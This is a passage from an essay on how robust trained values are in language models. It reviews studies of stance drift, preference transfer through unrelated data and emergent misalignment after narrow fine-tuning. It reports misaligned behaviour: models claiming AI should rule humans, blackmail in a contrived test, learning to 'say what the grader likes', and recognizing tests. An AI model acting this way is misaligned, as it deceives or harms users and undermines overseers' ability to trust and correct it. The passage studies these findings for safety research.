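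The comparison with developmental robustness is imperfect. Laboratories had selected the network designs for trainability and performance, and McGrath and colleagues' conjecture, if correct, would mean that training exposes networks to something like missing parts. Removing a neuron from a finished model is also more like injuring an adult animal than disturbing an embryo. The experiments with different seeds are closer to canalization because they vary the starting point and then let training finish. The resulting networks agree substantially in structure and skill, at least when the training recipe is good and the models are large enough.

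### Skills that the data require and values that they leave open

Models trained from different random seeds should converge on the same skills, because a model that can't repeat a name or match a verb to its subject makes worse predictions, and gradient descent corrects it whatever its seed. Training pushes values to converge in the same way only where different values lead to different predictions or rewards. Machine-learning researchers call a problem underspecified when several solutions fit the training data equally well. The usual sign is that models with similar test scores behave differently on unfamiliar data, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes.

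In a simple example from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different sets of artificial documents. One set explained a list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things. The other explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

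Bayes' rule shows why more conversations about the same cheeses would not settle the matter. If $A$ is the affordability explanation, $B$ the American one and $D$ the data, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both explanations predict the preferences equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and the preferences don't change the balance between the explanations left by earlier training. A single choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one would be more informative than a thousand repeated choices of cream cheese over Brie.

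A supporter of the analogy can answer that real training data are far more varied than a list of cheeses. Human writing contains millions of situations in which honesty conflicts with popularity, or kindness with obedience. Each one rules out some explanations of how people behave, so the data may specify human values quite well. This is a strong reason to expect models to converge on knowing what people value, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on those values. Much of the training meant to make them do so happens in post-training, which uses much less data.

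Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, add that training could miss the intended values even if they were the single best fit to the data. In Bayesian statistics, a simple solution can beat a more accurate but complex one until there is enough data. Let $\Delta L$ be the simple solution's extra loss per example and $\Delta C$ the complex solution's extra complexity. With $n$ examples, the simple solution wins roughly as long as

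$$n\,\Delta L<\Delta C\ln n$$

If $\Delta L$ is 0.01 and $\Delta C$ is 10, the simpler rule is favored up to about 9,100 examples. A simple rule such as "say what the grader likes" could therefore beat a more complicated one that describes when to disappoint the grader, if the two rarely conflict in training. Skills that are useful in nearly every sentence have a larger $\Delta L$, so the network should learn them sooner.

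The comparison between gradient descent and Bayesian inference has some experimental support, although the two are different processes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small networks that first approached a simple solution, which was a general method, and later moved to a more complex one, which was memorization. A preference for simplicity can therefore also help. This preference would favour the intended values if a network could represent one general reason to be honest more simply than a separate habit for each situation.

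## Robustness of values in trained language models

Training data constrain a model's skills more than its values, so researchers have to test the robustness of values directly. They train a model on text that expresses particular values, introduce a disturbance, and measure how its answers change. The disturbances vary between experiments, so the results can differ without contradicting each other. In one experiment, a model's opinions barely changed during a whole stage of training, while in another, training on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed how a model talked about unrelated subjects. The values that stayed stable were often not the ones a developer would want.

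### How early a model's stances form

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked when models acquire their views during post-training. The researchers saved copies of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, as training went on. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

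Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the smaller Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, and this shift came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the same model was only 1 point more likely to be neutral but 15 points more likely to be supportive. These shifts matched the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' makers were trying to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

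Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimization, using two popular sets of comparisons. The stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had put them. The largest change they list, in support for action on climate change, was 27 points, but most of the others were below 15.

This stability could mean that something buffered the stances, or that nothing pushed on them. Preference optimization makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, so if both express the same stance, their effects on the model's stance roughly cancel. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs about immigration, 520 of the preferred answers are supportive and so are 500 of the rejected ones. The net push toward support comes from only 20 pairs, while all 1,000 may push toward a friendlier tone. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the popular datasets differed much more in length,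 tone or style than in stance.

To create a stronger contrast, the team wrote its own comparisons for 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. Training the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) made it 53 points more supportive of immigration. Training it to prefer the opposed answers moved it only partway toward them. With PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, support changed by 0 points in one direction and 2 in the other. Weak contrast in the data therefore explains much of the earlier stability, but PPO also limited how far the model's stances moved.

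PPO does this through a penalty on departing from the fine-tuned model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this rule gives the answer with probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model supports a policy in 30% of its answers, and supportive answers then earn one extra point of reward. Support rises only to about 32% if the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model has weight $\beta=10$, but to about 54% if $\beta=1$. Bhatia and colleagues also saw larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. The penalty does buffer the model against change, but it preserves whatever leanings the model had after fine-tuning, including any the developers never noticed in the data.

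A team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models in 2026. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat at programming and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The team did not extend the claim to other model families. The comparison also doesn't show whether the later stages were unable to change these traits or just put little pressure on them.

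### Mixtures of opinion and orders of training

Since supervised fine-tuning has such a strong effect, the balance of views in its data matters. Liu and colleagues varied that balance using American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they built eleven corpora, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%.

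The study trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the others added DPO, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both in either order. Of the model's answers that matched the majority answer in either of two groups, the agreement score is the share that matched the first group's. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group.

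On reworded versions of questions covered in training, all three models exaggerated the majority view by an average of about 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the groups. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but usually not as far as the corpus did. Asking a model to reason before answering also brought its score close to the corpus mixture. The same trained model could therefore amplify or dampen an imbalance, depending on the question and how it was asked.

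The training path affected amplification more than the choice of model or groups. Amplification was weakest in paths that ended in GRPO, especially DPO followed by GRPO. It stayed strong when GRPO came before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers nearly all agree, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

They also tested how easily further training could remove a preference. They began with eleven copies of Llama, with scores from 0.00 (entirely Republican) to 0.99 (almost entirely Democratic). A second round of supervised fine-tuning could balance every copy, using a corpus that was 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced corpus left the copies close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach the balanced score of 0.5. When the training sequence included GRPO, some copies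 could not reach 0.5 with any mixture of opinions.

Two models with the same score could also differ in how easily pressure changed their answers. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that became Republican under three kinds of pressure, for models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt ordering the model to pick the other side | Shrinking the last stage's changes to the weights | Fine-tuning on opposing answers |
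|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Prompts almost never changed the answers of the models whose positions had reversed, but most of those answers flipped when Liu and colleagues partly undid the last stage of training. In tests that used only prompts, these models would have seemed the most robust of the three groups.

It is less clear that the models had learned opinions. The survey options were numbered, and when Liu and colleagues reversed their order, raising a group's share of the corpus usually lowered the model's agreement with that group. The models seem to have learned partly to choose certain numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the corpus's effect, especially on paths that went beyond supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary chat models have a similar weakness. Reversing the options changed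 about half of the answers from three such models, on average, compared with other formats.

### Stable across seeds but sensitive to data

Liu and colleagues trained the models on the Democratic and Republican answers with three different seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the path.

For Llama after supervised fine-tuning alone, changing the seed typically shifted agreement by 0.042. Moving the corpus from fully Republican to fully Democratic raised the same model's agreement from 0.00 to 0.99, an average of about one percentage point for each percentage point of the corpus changed. A typical change of seed therefore had about as much effect as changing 4% of the corpus.

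If the corpus mixture counts as part of the genome, these models had something like environmental canalization but very little genetic canalization. Diluting the opinions with other material didn't help much; the models still exaggerated the majority view when Liu and colleagues added five general-knowledge examples for every opinion.

The seed test was also narrow. A new seed changed the order of the data, the starting values of a small set of added weights and, in GRPO, the answers the model sampled. Every run of a given model started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment did not test the effect of random variation in pretraining, which permanently separated the good and bad models in Yang and Park's study of city locations.

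### Preferences carried by unrelated data

Preferences can spread through training data that contain no opinions, so removing opinions that developers dislike may not be enough to control a model's values. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers and had each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models from three families on those answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned the same way as their teachers, even on survey questions that had not appeared in the teachers' opinion training. The strength of the effect varied with how the teacher was trained and which smaller model was used.

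Google DeepMind researchers had a related problem with Gemini. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to cause many of its safety-related traits, so they tried to remove unwanted traits by filtering out the training examples that displayed them. This often had surprisingly little effect. They studied three traits that their fine-tuned Gemini had and other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They considered seven explanations for why filtering worked poorly. Hidden transfer of the kind Liu and colleagues measured could be part of the answer, because a filter for blackmail would keep a math solution written by a model inclined to blackmail.

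### The pull back toward pretraining

Fine-tuned models can also lose their new behaviour with further training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early explanation called elasticity. On this account, a pretrained model resists changes to its behaviour, and a model that has been changed tends to return toward its pretrained behaviour.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because better predictions allow shorter encodings. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets does best by sacrificing the small ones first. If $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how much further a disturbance moves the model from each, then roughly

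$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1=|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

In Ji and colleagues' derivation, if the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the model moves 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. They compare this to pulling on two connected springs, where the weaker one stretches more. The derivation assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data and a model that learns from all the datasets together. Developers train on them in stages, so the result is at best an approximation.

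In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster before levelling off. This rebound was stronger in larger models, across three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models pretrained on more text.

In a later experiment, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from a set of 15,000. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, and another contained examples with average gradients. Before this training, attempts to make the Qwen model comply with harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 18.4% of the time with the large-gradient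 examples and 5.8% with the average ones.

The large-gradient examples also moved the models' predictions away from those of the aligned versions and toward those of the pretrained versions. The shift was only partial, and the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version. Many of these examples asked for a very short answer where an aligned model would normally write a long one. The models may have become less safe because of this mismatch in format, even though the data contained nothing harmful. Bach and colleagues consider their evidence on the direction of the gradients preliminary.

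Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account, in which models rebound from bad behaviour as well as good. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

$$R=-p_{+}c_{+}+p_{-}c_{-}$$

where $p_{+}$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $p_{-}$ is the probability of any other answer, and $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ measure how far each kind of answer is concentrated on a few wordings. If both concentrations are 0.5, a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.4, which pulls it toward worse behaviour. One that gives them 10% of the time has a force of +0.4, which pulls it toward better behaviour. If both concentrations fall to 0.1, the forces shrink to −0.08 and +0.08. Training on more varied examples should therefore make a behaviour harder to reverse, and Huang and colleagues' experiments on safety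 fit this prediction.

The rebound happens only while the model is training on new data. If those data matched the model's own answers exactly, their effect would cancel the rebound and the model would not change. An embryo's feedback, by contrast, corrects a disturbance without new information from outside.

The two theories also disagree about whether a model has a default behaviour that it tends to return to. In Ji and colleagues' theory, training buffers the model around its pretrained behaviour. Pretraining text contains both honest and dishonest conduct, so a model that reliably returned to that behaviour would be robust around the wrong outcome. Huang and colleagues' theory has no such default, and gives developers more hope of recovering a model that has gone wrong.

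### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on many unrelated ones. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers, and comparable fine-tuning on harmless code did not produce the effect.

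This result is among the hardest to reconcile with the view that trained values are canalized. Pretraining and full post-training had shaped the model's behavior, yet a comparatively tiny amount of further training changed that behavior in areas the new data didn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment has since appeared in models of many families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusted only a minimal set of added weights.

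Its frequency is harder to establish. The same paper cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when researchers move the cutoff for a bad one. Some measures also fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers often count an answer as misaligned if a judging model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Moving either cutoff can change the rate without any change in the model, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

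One likely cause is that the narrow lesson is underspecified, like the cheese preferences. Risky financial advice fits the rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about money" equally well, and the broader rule may be simpler for a network to represent. The title of a talk by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, summarizes the point.

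*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the broad rule to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were associated with personas before the harmful fine-tuning began. That fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout the fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero and made the answers more coherent, while removing an equally large random set left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning was enough to make it misaligned.

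Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They then varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model's broader behaviour better aligned, and found no strong example. In their experiments, broad misalignment was a fairly robust outcome of the training.

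These results resemble the phenocopies in flies, where heat pushes development into a neighbouring valley. Fine-tuning may likewise select a bad character that pretraining has already produced. The resemblance is limited because the misalignment varies across questions and researchers have not consistently found a sharp switch. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested, partly because different teams have tested their explanations on different models and data.

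### Restoring a character that has shifted

Easily shifted values may also be easy to restore. If a few thousand bad examples can select a bad character, a few good examples might bring back the original character. Developers could then treat misalignment as a fault to repair when it appears.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first seemed to confirm this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became emergently misaligned in the first stage, recovered within 40 examples in the second, and stayed aligned in the third despite the risky advice. Recovery seemed to have made the model robust.

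But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent buffering had depended on a superficial difference in length. They tested one model and mostly used one dataset, though they saw similar trends with medical advice.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Huang and colleagues found that alignment training works faster the second time, even after other fine-tuning has made the earlier alignment hard to see. This held for both emergent misalignment and ordinary safety training. The two studies are compatible, since a second recovery can be faster than the first and still need more than 40 examples.

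In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) showed that repair can also work for many other faults. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten faults, including deception and excessive flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, existing tests could measure all ten faults, and a developer can't use this approach on a fault that nobody has noticed.

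Because a model's values are easy to repair, they also depend on whoever trained it last. A company can check and repair a model before releasing it, but anyone can undo the repair if the company publishes the weights instead of keeping them private. Training a model to resist later changes reduces this risk, but also makes it somewhat harder for the developers to correct the model themselves. Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning is more selective, because it blocks one known route to misalignment and still lets the model learn the new task.

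### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights and fairly short training on a single kind of data. Small models allow broad comparisons, such as the 495 combinations of model, group comparison, training path and opinion mixture in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. But a frontier model may respond differently, because it has learned more, has trained longer on complex tasks, and may recognize when someone is testing it.

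Some findings carry over. The Gemini comparison supports Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning is important, and researchers first observed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a commercial model. Other findings are harder to extrapolate. Ji and colleagues saw the rebound grow between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, but a trend across three small sizes can't establish what happens in models many times larger. Specific numbers, such as the variation between seeds, are even less likely to transfer.

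Evidence about frontier models comes largely from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. This resembles an inference from one generation of embryos to the next, and it depends on the new training being similar enough to the old. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

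In October 2026, the evaluation group METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe poses a low risk whatever its values are, so METR's conclusion is little evidence that training has made those values robust.
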